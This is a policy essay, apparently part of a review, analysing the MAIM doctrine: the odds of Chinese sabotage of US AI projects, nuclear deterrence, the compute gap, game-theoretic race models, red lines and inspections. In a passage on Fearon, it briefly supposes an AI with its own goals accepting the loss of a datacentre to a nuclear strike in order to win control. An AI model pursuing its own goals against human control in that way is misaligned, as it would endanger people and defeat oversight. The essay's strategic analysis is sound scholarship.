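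Multiplying Delaney's three figures gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about a 25% chance that the threat or use of sabotage slows AI development by at least six months. The other 75% consists of a 30% chance that China never expects disempowerment, a 28% chance that it does but fails to cause a serious delay, and a 17% chance that it does serious damage and the United States refuses to back down. The last of these outcomes is probably the most dangerous.

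The intolerability premise corresponds to Delaney's first two claims, which have a combined probability of 42%, while the third concerns whether deterrence would work. The correspondence is only rough because he defines the second claim by the damage done. A successful hacking campaign that carried little risk of war would satisfy it, but a missile strike that caused less than six months' delay would not, even though the strike would be much better evidence that China found the situation intolerable.

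The figures also cover only China, whereas the premise is about every capable rival. The doctrine could still work with one willing saboteur. If Russia also had a 42% chance of acting, and the two countries decided independently, there would be a 66% chance that at least one would act but only an 18% chance that both would.

Delaney multiplies his three probabilities on the grounds that the claims are largely independent. He needs this assumption if the figures are unconditional probabilities. But he worded the second claim as conditional on the first, and the third as conditional on both. If he estimated the figures that way, multiplying them is correct whether or not the claims are independent.

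People find it hard to keep such conditions in mind, though, and the two 60% figures may reflect his general impressions of how China and the United States behave. If so, correlation could matter a great deal, because three claims with these individual probabilities could all be true together with any probability from zero to 60%. If China were sure that it would be disempowered, it would be more willing to attack, and its evident conviction would make its threats more believable, which would push the answer above 25%. Delaney mentions another link of this kind, which is that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. The correlation could also run in the other direction, because the more decisive superintelligence looks, the more reason the United States has to continue despite attacks.

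All these numbers are one analyst's judgements and are not based on a survey or a statistical record of similar cases. Two readers who commented on the review reached quite different conclusions. One was 90% confident that China would be worried enough to sabotage American AI and 70% confident that the United States would back down. This reader thought China 95% likely to use milder methods, such as cyberattacks, but only about 20% likely to launch direct strikes. Multiplying these figures gives about 60% for the mild version of the doctrine and 13% for the severe one (the reader wrote 17%). The answer therefore depends largely on whether hacking, which states already do to each other without going to war, counts as refusing to tolerate a monopoly.

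The other reader was far more sceptical than Delaney about the first claim. This reader pictured China's leaders as elderly officials who had spent their careers rising through the party and would find the idea outlandish. Confident technology executives could always assure them that China was only slightly behind. The reader thought the leaders would keep the possibility of disempowerment in mind but would probably not risk a war over it.

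### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect a country

The political scientist James Fearon, known for a 1995 theory of why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off, rejects the belief that a monopoly on advanced AI would disempower a nuclear-armed rival. He argues this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). His use of "AGI" includes superintelligence.

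Before nuclear weapons, a country had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear-armed country can destroy those cities even while it is losing on the battlefield, so superior forces no longer make conquest safe. Fearon's example is North Korea, whose population is 7% of America's and whose economy is tiny by comparison. The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads but cannot safely invade, and it has not been able to make the Kim regime stop developing weapons. Fearon infers that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a country take over a nuclear-armed rival.

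He compares conflict between great powers before the nuclear age to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Nuclear weapons make conflict more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome, and a government fighting for its survival cares a great deal.

To escape this situation, the owner of a superintelligence would need either a nearly perfect defence against nuclear weapons or a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's weapons at about the same time. Suppose an enemy has 100 weapons in separate places and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker has only about a 37% chance of destroying them all.

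Fearon mainly objects that nobody could know how likely the attack would be to succeed. It would depend on thousands of uncertain steps, and no one could rehearse it against the real enemy. Better intelligence does not provide the test data that rehearsals would. The defender can also add decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks.

He thinks a perfect defence is even less likely. Missiles can change course unpredictably or arrive in greater numbers than the defender can track. A country could also smuggle small nuclear weapons into the enemy's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs, or hide them on the seabed. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop, apparently in part as a response to American missile defences. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, a country could move its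 missile submarines to a large lake, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

Fearon admits that his argument would fail against an AI that could control people's minds, but he does not expect one. He also objects to debates in which one side may invent any power for a future AI. If people take such powers seriously, he writes, it makes little sense to race for them, because nobody could trust even their own government with them. He writes that the only rational course would then be to destroy this kind of research everywhere.

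Fearon's case against conquest is strong, and it applies directly to the doctrine because the two states most likely to sabotage an American project, China and Russia, already have the nuclear weapons that he expects to protect them. But a state could suffer serious losses without being conquered. Fearon accepts that AI could help a country take territory of marginal importance from a nuclear-armed rival, and his examples of AI's conventional military uses include a Chinese attack on Taiwan. A country might also stay independent but cease to be a great power, which would count as disempowerment under Delaney's definition.

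Another weakness is that most of Fearon's countermeasures take time to build, so AI might improve an attacker's chances before the defender had responded. He concedes that efforts to restore a secure deterrent could be costly and dangerous, and that in a severe crisis each side might fear that the other was about to strike. He still considers a planned first strike unlikely, because few leaders would think the gains worth the risk.

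None of this addresses the fear of losing control, on which Fearon says he has no considered view. Nuclear deterrence works on governments because they don't want to lose their cities. The first of the two readers who commented on Delaney's review pointed out that an AI with its own goals might not mind losing a datacentre to a nuclear strike if it could still win in the end, so it could act with a much smaller advantage than a government would need. If Fearon is right, the danger of a rogue AI is the better reason for a nuclear power to sabotage a rival's project.

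### Beliefs and facts

Even if Fearon is right, leaders may not believe him. In the next chapter of the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that the stability of an AI race depends more on what decision-makers expect than on how close anyone is to AGI or what AGI would do. He does not discuss Fearon's chapter, but the editors contrast the two arguments. They point out that a government might attack because it feared a rival was close to a disarming first strike, even if such a strike was technically impossible.

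Mueller compares a state that expects to lose the race to Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war because the alternative looked worse. A false belief could have the same effect on Beijing as a true one. He therefore advises a leading country with a nervous rival not to exaggerate the military potential of AGI. He acknowledges that this will be difficult in the United States, where AI companies have strong reasons to make dramatic claims to attract investment and the government has little influence over what they say.

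Mueller's argument can also count against the intolerability premise, because a government may be calm when it ought to be afraid. He suggests Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy their work and put it to better use. In that case they would want American research to continue, since they would be spying on it. They might also doubt that Washington could control a private company's AGI. Mueller thinks leaders rarely take large risks knowingly when they go to war, and that great-power wars remain the easiest to deter because the losses they bring are so obvious.

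Fearon and Mueller can both be right if Fearon describes what a monopoly would do and Mueller describes what could lead a government to attack. A monopoly's actual effects can still influence the decision to attack, because a navy knows how well its submarines hide and can tell its leaders. But the premise is about leaders' thinking, so only evidence of what they believe can settle it.

### How far apart the United States and China are

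A rival's progress toward superintelligence threatens a country's leaders only if it opens a large gap between the two countries. Wildeford and Delaney gave three reasons why it might not: AI may improve gradually, China may steal American models, and nuclear weapons may keep their deterrent value. A reader who defended the doctrine replied that it concerns this very gap, since neither country would have much reason to attack if both could be sure of staying close throughout. The reader added that stealing a rival's model could count as a maiming attack because it narrows the gap.

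Most estimates put Chinese AI models six to nine months behind American ones. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index, found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. In November 2026 the writer Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. The lag may be growing. Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers, could increase it to nine months.

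Comparisons of test scores make the gap look much smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives Stanford's figure of 2.7% for the gap between the best American and Chinese models. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, puts it at around 3% and calls this the lowest on record. These figures need not contradict the others, because if the best score rose by 5% a year, a 3% gap would represent about seven months of progress. But a Chinese official who reads that the gap is 3% may feel much safer than one who reads that it is eight months.

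The gap can also be larger than average in abilities that matter in a conflict, such as hacking. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. British and American government testers reported in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that it performed significantly below the newest frontier models with strong cyber abilities.

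The difference in computing power is far larger. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI datacentres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated the buildings' power capacity from the cooling equipment, and which chips were inside from Huawei's chip sales. They put the site's computing power at about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI datacentre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives a central projection equivalent to 141,000 H100s for early 2028, still far below Colossus 2's current capacity.

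This compares only two sites, and China could in principle spread its chips over many smaller datacentres. But national estimates also show a large American advantage. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at about nine to one, and Wang puts it at roughly seven to one. The gap will be hard for China to close with its own chips, since Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

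A lead of seven or eight months does not give the United States anything like a monopoly today. In a recursion, though, its advantage in computing power would become an advantage in researchers. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart. Research does not speed up in proportion to computing power, so he thinks the American laboratory might do research 1.9 times as fast if the two laboratories' AI systems were equally capable. At that rate it would gain almost 11 months of progress on its competitor every year, measured at the competitor's pace.

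Parrack also warns that China could erase much or all of the American lead overnight by stealing models or research secrets. Theft would be safer for China than sabotage, but it would not provide the chips China lacks. He calculates that even if the two countries had equally good AI, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. China already tolerates a computing gap of about this size, so the gap alone has not proved intolerable. Its leaders might judge the gap differently once AI running on those chips could do the work of scientists and soldiers.

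## What formal models say about racing, sabotage and preventive attack

James Fearon's 1995 theory of war explains why a government might launch a preventive attack even when both sides would be better off with a settlement. A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep to one, because its rival knows the rising state will be able to demand more once it is strong. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

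An example with invented numbers shows how an expected shift in power can lead to war. Two states, one declining and one rising, are dividing something worth 10, spread evenly over ten years. If they fight, each loses 1 and the winner gets everything from then on. This year the declining state would have a 60% chance of winning, so war is worth 5 to it and 3 to its rival, and both would do better by splitting the 10 into six and four. But from next year the declining state's chance of winning would be only 20%. A war over the remaining nine years would then be worth 0.8 to it, and the rising state would have no reason to offer more. Even if the rising state gave up everything in the first year, the declining state could expect only 1.8 from peace, compared with 5 from war now, so it attacks.

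Neither state in this example is mistaken about the other, so better information would not prevent the war. But if the shift were smaller, and the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 58%, peace could be worth up to 5.22 to it and it would have no reason to attack.

A monopoly on superintelligence could shift power far more than any ordinary arms build-up. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race, and think it especially plausible if a state cannot credibly commit not to dominate others. But Fearon himself, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI would shift power between nuclear-armed states enough to justify a pre-emptive attack.

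### Promising not to abuse a monopoly

The builder of a superintelligence could try to solve the commitment problem by making its promises believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) models this as a game between a builder and a rival. The builder is either restrained or aggressive, and only the builder knows which. It first signals good intentions. The rival then decides whether to start a preventive war, which would hurt both sides and end the game. If the rival does not attack, the builder gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it to threaten the rival's survival.

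A builder could spend a great deal of money up front to signal that it will not dominate its rival, but an aggressive builder would spend the money too. It has even more to gain from avoiding a war, since it plans to dominate the rival later, and money already spent does not discourage it from doing so. A penalty that applies only if the builder breaks its promise works better, though in the model it restrains an aggressive builder only if it is at least as large as the gain from domination.

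That gain could be enormous, and the usual penalties look small by comparison. Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other countries may have no way to punish a state that has become much more powerful than they are. Patell and Guest suggest that the builder could place valuable assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its word, but a sum that looks huge today might seem trivial after years of AI-driven growth. The builder's intentions can also change, since a restrained government may lose an election or come to like its new power.

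The problem is easier if the rival is unsure about the builder's intentions. Suppose the rival thinks the builder is aggressive with probability *a*, and expects to lose *L* if dominated and *c* if it goes to war. It attacks only when *aL* is greater than *c*. If domination is five times as bad as war, the rival won't attack while *a* is below 20%. A promise that lowered its estimate from 30% to 15% would therefore prevent an attack, even if the rival still had serious doubts. Patell and Guest think real governments would be uncertain about the builder's intentions, and also about whether a decisive advantage is possible at all.

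The game cannot serve as evidence for the intolerability premise, because it assumes that domination is worse for the rival than a preventive war.

### A worked example

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows what a rival would have to believe before it attacked. Suppose the rival values parity at 1 and life under the other state's monopoly at *m*. An *m* close to 0 means the rival would lose almost everything it cares about, while an *m* close to 1 means the monopoly would change little for it. An ally that expected to benefit might even put *m* above 1.

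The project will produce a monopoly with probability *q*, so a rival that does nothing expects to lose *q*(1 − *m*). A strike on the project works with probability *s* and escalates into a wider war with probability *e*, in which case the rival loses *C*. The rival should strike if *sq*(1 − *m*) > *eC*.

Suppose that a strike has an even chance of working, that the project is certain to succeed if left alone, and that striking carries a 10% chance of a war with a loss of 3. The expected loss from striking is then 0.30. If *m* is 0.2, the expected benefit is 0.40 and the rival strikes. If *m* is 0.5, the benefit is only 0.25 and the rival tolerates the monopoly. The rival also holds back if *m* is 0.2 but *q* falls to 0.7, because the benefit is then 0.28. Modest doubt about whether the project will succeed is enough to stop the rival here, even though it considers the monopoly just as bad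 as before.

With these figures and a project that is certain to succeed, the rival will fight over any monopoly that leaves it with less than 0.4. A cyberattack with a 1% chance of escalating would have an expected loss of 0.03, so the rival would launch one against any monopoly that left it with less than 0.94.

Suppose the builder values stopping at 1, a monopoly at *g*, and a sabotaged project at 1 − *k*. If it expects a strike that succeeds with probability *s*, it will race when (1 − *s*)*g* + *s*(1 − *k*) > 1. With *s* at 0.5 and *g* at 2, sabotage deters the builder only if *k* is greater than 1, that is, only if it would lose more from a failed attempt than parity is worth. A wrecked datacentre would be a much smaller loss, so the builder would also have to fear further punishment or a war.

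Deterrence is much easier if sabotage is reliable. In general, the loss *k* must be greater than (1 − *s*)(*g* − 1)/*s*. If strikes work 90% of the time and *g* is still 2, a loss of about 0.11 is enough, and the cost of the project itself might be that large. If strikes work half the time but a monopoly is worth 5, the loss must be greater than 4. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on whether AI projects are as easy to disrupt as Hendrycks and colleagues claim.

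Repeated strikes would also help deterrence. If a rival found the first strike worthwhile but it failed, a second would be worthwhile too, provided nothing else had changed. Three attempts, each with even odds of success, have an 87.5% chance of stopping the project, which reduces the loss needed for deterrence from 1 to about 0.14. But each attempt brings another chance of war, and the builder would probably improve its defences after the first.

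The calculation also assumes that both states stay at parity if the builder stops. If the builder expected its rival to race ahead, and so valued stopping at only 0.6, the loss needed to deter it would rise from 1 to 1.8. A threat of sabotage therefore works better when the builder can also keep the rival from racing ahead.

### Whether the doctrine has a Nash equilibrium

Critics argue that MAIM, unlike MAD, has no Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies where no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. They say the prize for building superintelligence is so large that somebody will always race or attack.

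The objection is wrong if taken literally. The mathematician John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium, as long as the players may choose at random between their options. And if racing were the best choice whatever the other side did, mutual racing would be an equilibrium. Some critics describe the prize as infinite, and Nash's theorem does not cover games with infinite prizes. But an infinite prize would make even a tiny chance of success outweigh any finite punishment, so critics who rely on it are assuming their conclusion.

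The objection is more interesting as a claim that no equilibrium involves restraint. The worked example can test this if the builder moves first and the rival sees what it does. Take the case where a strike has even odds and a monopoly is worth 2 to the builder:

- If *m* is 0.5, the rival would not strike, so the builder races and may get its monopoly.
- If *m* is 0.2 and *k* is 0.2, the rival strikes, but the builder races anyway because it expects 1.4 from racing and 1 from stopping.
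- If *m* is 0.2 and *k* is 1.2, the builder expects only 0.9 from racing, so it stops.

Each of these outcomes is an equilibrium, and the last is the stalemate the doctrine predicts. Restraint is therefore possible, but only if the rival would actually strike and the strike would hurt the builder. The example also assumes that the rival can see the project and reach it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats both as conditions for a stable regime.

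A Nash equilibrium is also a weak standard, because it can rest on a bluff. Suppose *m* is 0.5, so the rival would rather live with the monopoly than strike, but it threatens to strike anyway. If *k* is 1.2 and the builder believes the threat, the builder stops and the threat is never tested. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. Game theorists usually also require that a player would want to carry out its threat if the moment came. Under the intolerability premise, rivals would meet this requirement.

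Comparing MAIM with MAD can mislead because building a weapon and using it are different games. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates the building game with a bomb that costs 1 to build and lets its owner take 2 from an unarmed opponent. Each side does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and both end up worse off by 1. MAD applies only afterwards, when both sides are armed. MAIM has to prevent a state from building at all, and a state that evades sabotage keeps the whole prize.

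### When states might stop without a threat

Several models leave out sabotage and address whether states would ever stop racing voluntarily. People often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argue against this view, illustrate it with a game in which each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3. They warn that only the order of these numbers is meaningful.

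*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), shows when a race to AGI would be a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less attention to safety. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first to do so gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls to *x*, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the extra danger.

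Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this is greater than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The study assigns no numbers to these quantities, so the table uses invented values to show one country's expected payoff when *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25.

| | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries are cautious | 6 | 6 |
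| It accelerates and its rival is cautious | 7 | 5 |
| It is cautious and its rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |
| Both countries accelerate | 5 | 3 |

When the shared cost is 1, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. When it is 3, each does better by matching what it expects its rival to do, so mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. Economists call this a coordination game, and its outcome depends on whether each side can convince the other that it will hold back.

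Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until one of them builds AGI. In the meantime, the countries can earn something from ordinary AI, and each can punish the other for accelerating. In the simplest version, where each country picks one pace and sticks to it, the example with a shared cost of 1 no longer has to end in a race. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, both countries will stay cautious as long as caution earns them at least 0.12 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, caution must earn them more than 1 extra per round. The model holds this chance constant, but in reality it would probably rise as AGI came closer, so restraint might break down when it mattered most.

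### Why a bigger disaster may not stop a race

In the coordination game, a country won't slow down while its rival accelerates, however bad the disaster, because it would suffer the disaster either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) builds a theory on this point. In its model, two states are close to AGI and each must decide whether to deploy first. With probability π, AGI is safe, and the leader gets AGI's value *V* while the follower gets roughly nothing. Otherwise, both lose *D*. Deploying also reduces the leader's payoff by *I*.

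The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so a state will deploy as soon as π*V* is greater than *I*, however terrible the disaster would be. Suppose π is 0.8 and *I* is 8. Both states will rush to deploy once AGI is worth more than 10. But if the disaster would cause a loss of 100, deploying is worth the risk only when AGI is worth more than 35, and if the loss would be 1,000, only above 260. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". It grows as the disaster gets worse, because only the upper threshold rises.

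Waiting offers no protection in Tan's race, but under nuclear deterrence a state that decides not to launch a first strike can expect to survive. The prospect of a more destructive war therefore gives it a stronger reason to wait.

Confidence in its own safety work strengthens a state's incentive to deploy AGI first. If it thinks its AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, and a disaster would mean a loss of 100, deploying first cuts its expected loss from 30 to 20. In the example, that reduction of 10 is more than the whole cost of deployment, so the state would deploy AGI that had no value at all just to keep its rival from deploying something it considers more dangerous.

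In Tan's model, states can only lead or follow, and adding sabotage changes the result. A state that stops its rival's project also prevents the disaster that the project might have caused. In the same example, the follower has an expected loss of 20 from a disaster that would do 100 in damage, so a strike with a 50% chance of success would reduce its expected loss by 10. If the disaster would do 1,000 in damage, the strike would reduce the expected loss by 100. The danger of disaster, which fails to slow the race, is therefore a strong reason for sabotage, provided that the saboteur does not then deploy its own AGI just as recklessly.

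*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion by assuming that a state can reduce the danger by pausing, even if its rival does not. A state that pauses still has some chance of winning, and if it wins, its superintelligence is safe. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control. A safe victory is worth 1, and a loss of control lowers everyone's payoff by *C*. Losing to a rival that keeps control is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage.

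The results depend on how close the race is. If the two states are level in a winner-take-all race and the technology is fairly predictable, the paper's formulas show that mutual restraint becomes stable when *C* exceeds about 1.6. A state that knows its rival is racing will pause only when *C* exceeds about 8.9. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of victory, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

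RAND's model and Tan's treat the two sides as equals, so they cannot produce a result that appears when one side has a large lead. Suppose one state would have an 88% chance of winning if both chose the same policy. When *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it can catch up only by being reckless. The paper calls this situation "Subversion". If sabotage were possible, the leader would have a strong reason to use it against the laggard. The attacker might then be the United States, whereas discussions of MAIM usually imagine China sabotaging an American project.

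The outcome also depends on who suffers when something goes wrong. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game where the risk reduces only the unsafe player's payoff. When players must choose between always being safe and always being unsafe, mutual recklessness is the only equilibrium if the maximum risk is below about 51%. Between 51% and 92%, both mutual caution and mutual recklessness are equilibria, and above 92% only mutual caution is. A high enough risk stops this race because a cautious player escapes the disaster. The risk must be very high, since a player who races alone gets about twice as much as a player in a safe pair, before allowing for the risk.

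### When every state prefers to sabotage

A more recent RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), does include sabotage. It models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma where cooperation would bring the fastest economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and each makes the situation less stable.

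This supports the prediction that states will interfere with each other's projects, but not the claim that the threat of sabotage will keep them from racing. If sabotage is a dominant strategy, a state will sabotage its rival even when the rival is cooperating, so the rival gains no safety from restraint and has no reason to change its behaviour. Deterrence requires a conditional threat, under which a state that holds back can expect others to leave it alone.

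Root then adds shared dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI. These could make cooperation on nonproliferation possible. The result resembles the earlier RAND study, where mutual restraint becomes stable once the shared harm is large enough. It also fits the long-term hope behind the doctrine that states will move from sabotage to negotiated limits. But without these shared dangers, fear of a monopoly leaves the two countries in the model sabotaging each other.

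The two RAND papers differ on whether repeated play encourages restraint. Abraham and colleagues find that it can, because a country that accelerates now may face retaliation later. Root finds that it strengthens the incentive to compete. Both findings can be right for their own games, since repetition helps only when the players have enough to gain from future cooperation. Determining which game the United States and China are playing requires empirical evidence.

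### Payoffs that nobody has measured

In each of these models, how bad life would be under another state's monopoly must be either assumed or left open. Abraham and colleagues give the second country a positive payoff, reasoning that it would benefit as AGI spread. Tan gives it a payoff of roughly zero because he expects the winner to dominate it completely. Roussel and colleagues allow any payoff from zero to the full value of victory. In Patell and Guest's model, the loser would have preferred a war.

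These choices largely determine the results. In Tan's example, where a disaster means a loss of 100, the suicide region disappears if the follower gets about 42% of the value of a safe AGI. A treaty that guaranteed such a share would then do more to prevent a reckless race than any warning about the danger. But a government might not believe it would receive its share, because the winner would face the same commitment problem when the time came to hand it over.

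Some results do not depend on particular numbers. An aggressive state can always imitate a restrained one by spending money in advance. If a rival's AGI would be just as dangerous as a state's own, the risk of a disaster that strikes everyone equally gives that state no reason to let the rival go first. A threat of sabotage deters less as the prize grows. None of these results shows that a government would risk a war.

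The 15% risk of catastrophe in Roussel and colleagues' paper is the closest thing to a measurement. It draws on surveys of AI researchers, but it is still a choice within a wide range of opinion. With a 5% risk, the threshold for stable mutual restraint between equal states would rise from about 1.6 to 2.9 in their formulas, because each state would be less afraid of its own recklessness.

They also argue that governments and the public increasingly fear a loss of control, citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. This is reasonable evidence that concern grew after 2023. But a poll in which most Americans call AI a threat to humanity cannot show whether their government thinks losing control would be twice or nine times as bad as victory would be good. It is even weaker evidence of how the Chinese government would view an American superintelligence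 that stayed under control.

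## Whether the threat of sabotage would deter, and what critics propose instead

A government that would fight to prevent a rival's monopoly may still fail to deter the rival from seeking one. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line. The rival must be unable to take the forbidden step without crossing it, and the threatening state must be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly. Two more concern the threat, which the rival must believe and which requires both the means and the will to attack. The last two are that the rival must stand to lose more than it would gain by going ahead, and must give some weight to such calculations.

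Abecassis accepts that states won't stay passive while others build whatever AI they like, but he objects to sabotage as a way of stopping them. Most of the doctrine's other critics also focus on that point.

### Red lines and gradual progress

In nuclear deterrence, a missile launch is an unmistakable trigger. Wildeford and Delaney find nothing comparable in AI, where a state can advance in small steps, none of which looks worth a war. Strategists call this "salami slicing". Abecassis adds that the dangerous step may not be a separate step. A company that trains a model to program better probably also makes it better at AI research, whether or not it intends to. Even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and its abilities can grow after training as they connect it to better tools. A line around dangerous abilities would therefore cover much of ordinary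 AI development.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Delaney similarly notes that it is unclear exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but that Russia would probably intrude more often if it knew that nothing would happen. Mueller points out in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that a vague threat may keep an opponent further away than a precise line, which the opponent can safely go right up to.

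These examples show that deterrence does not need a sharp line. They are less helpful for AI, because in each of them the defender knows that something has happened, such as a blackout or an aircraft crossing the border, and the only doubt is how serious it has to be to warrant a response. When a company hands a little more of its research to AI each month, there may be no event for a rival to respond to.

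### Automated research as a red line

Hendrycks and Khoja themselves draw the line at an intelligence recursion. By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the research at the leading companies, though Wang, in his warning that November, treated full automation as still to come. The companies were approaching the line gradually, as the critics had predicted.

A rival that waits for AI research to become fully autonomous before acting may find that most of the speedup it feared has already happened. As a rough calculation, suppose AI does a share *f* of the work almost instantly, while people do the rest at their old pace. Research then goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. The pace doubles if AI does half the work, and rises fivefold at 80% and tenfold at 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed a tenfold speedup for a full recursion. Waiting for experiments to run would lower these figures, but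 it would also slow a laboratory with no human researchers.

Companies could also exploit the word "fully". A company could keep a few employees to approve each new design and insist that people were still in charge, although someone who approves hundreds of designs a day is hardly supervising them. The amount of supervision that remains matters a great deal for the danger of losing control, but much less for the danger of domination, which depends on how fast the leader is moving. A limit on the computing power that AI systems may use for research would address the danger of domination more directly, and might be easier to check.

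Any such limit would have to bind both sides, because Washington could hardly threaten China for automating AI research while letting American companies do the same. Gradual progress gives governments time to discuss this before anyone reaches full automation, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope they will.

### Seeing what a rival is doing

Even a well-chosen limit is useless if nobody can tell when a state has broken it. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, describes two ways a government could misread its rival. If American spies noticed China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a sprint to superintelligence and sabotage the project needlessly. Washington might also fail to act in time if its spies missed a powerful new model design.

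Arnold, a political scientist, thinks governments will rely too much on what they can count most easily, such as chips and datacentres. New algorithms can matter as much and are harder to see. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with R1, a model that needed much less money and infrastructure than its American competitors.

When the danger is rare, most alarms can be false even if detection is fairly reliable. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a rival has begun a recursion, and that an intelligence service would detect a real one 90% of the time but would also raise the alarm 10% of the time when there was none. An alarm would then be genuine in only about 16% of cases. Cutting the rate of false alarms to 1% would raise this to about 65%. A frightened government might approve a covert cyberattack on a 16% chance, but it would need much better evidence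 to justify a missile strike.

Spies would also have many laboratories to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen in the United States developing frontier models, some spread over several sites. He thinks China has the easier task, because American companies have been careless about security and Chinese counterintelligence faces fewer restrictions at home. Chinese companies publish many of their models, which gives American analysts something to examine. But either state might release false information to make its project look less advanced. A state that feared sabotage would have good reason to do this, so its rival would have reason to distrust any reassuring information. Spying could also speed up the race, since an agent who can check on a project can often steal from it.

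Hendrycks and Khoja are right that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, with or without their doctrine. But that doesn't show that threats of sabotage would deter rivals under these conditions, and a government choosing a strategy needs to know whether they would.

They propose using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Abecassis finds this circular because a state can't credibly threaten to respond to violations it can't detect, and it won't be able to detect them until the threat has produced inspections. He suggests that the state might have to escape this problem by threatening things unrelated to dangerous AI, which its rival would have good reason to resist as blackmail. His objection seems too strict, because ordinary espionage can support a vague threat, if not a precise one. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect deterrence to start with whatever each state can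 do alone.

Persuading states to accept the inspections may be harder. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter for Kreps and colleagues, compare AI with nuclear energy. An inspector can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's conventional forces, but an AI inspector would probably have to see algorithms, training data and plans for using them, which would expose military and commercial secrets far beyond the matter in dispute. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for instance by running military AI on distinct hardware. That could help with drones and warships, but it would do little to expose a recursion, which might look like a company improving its products.

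### How much time a rival would have

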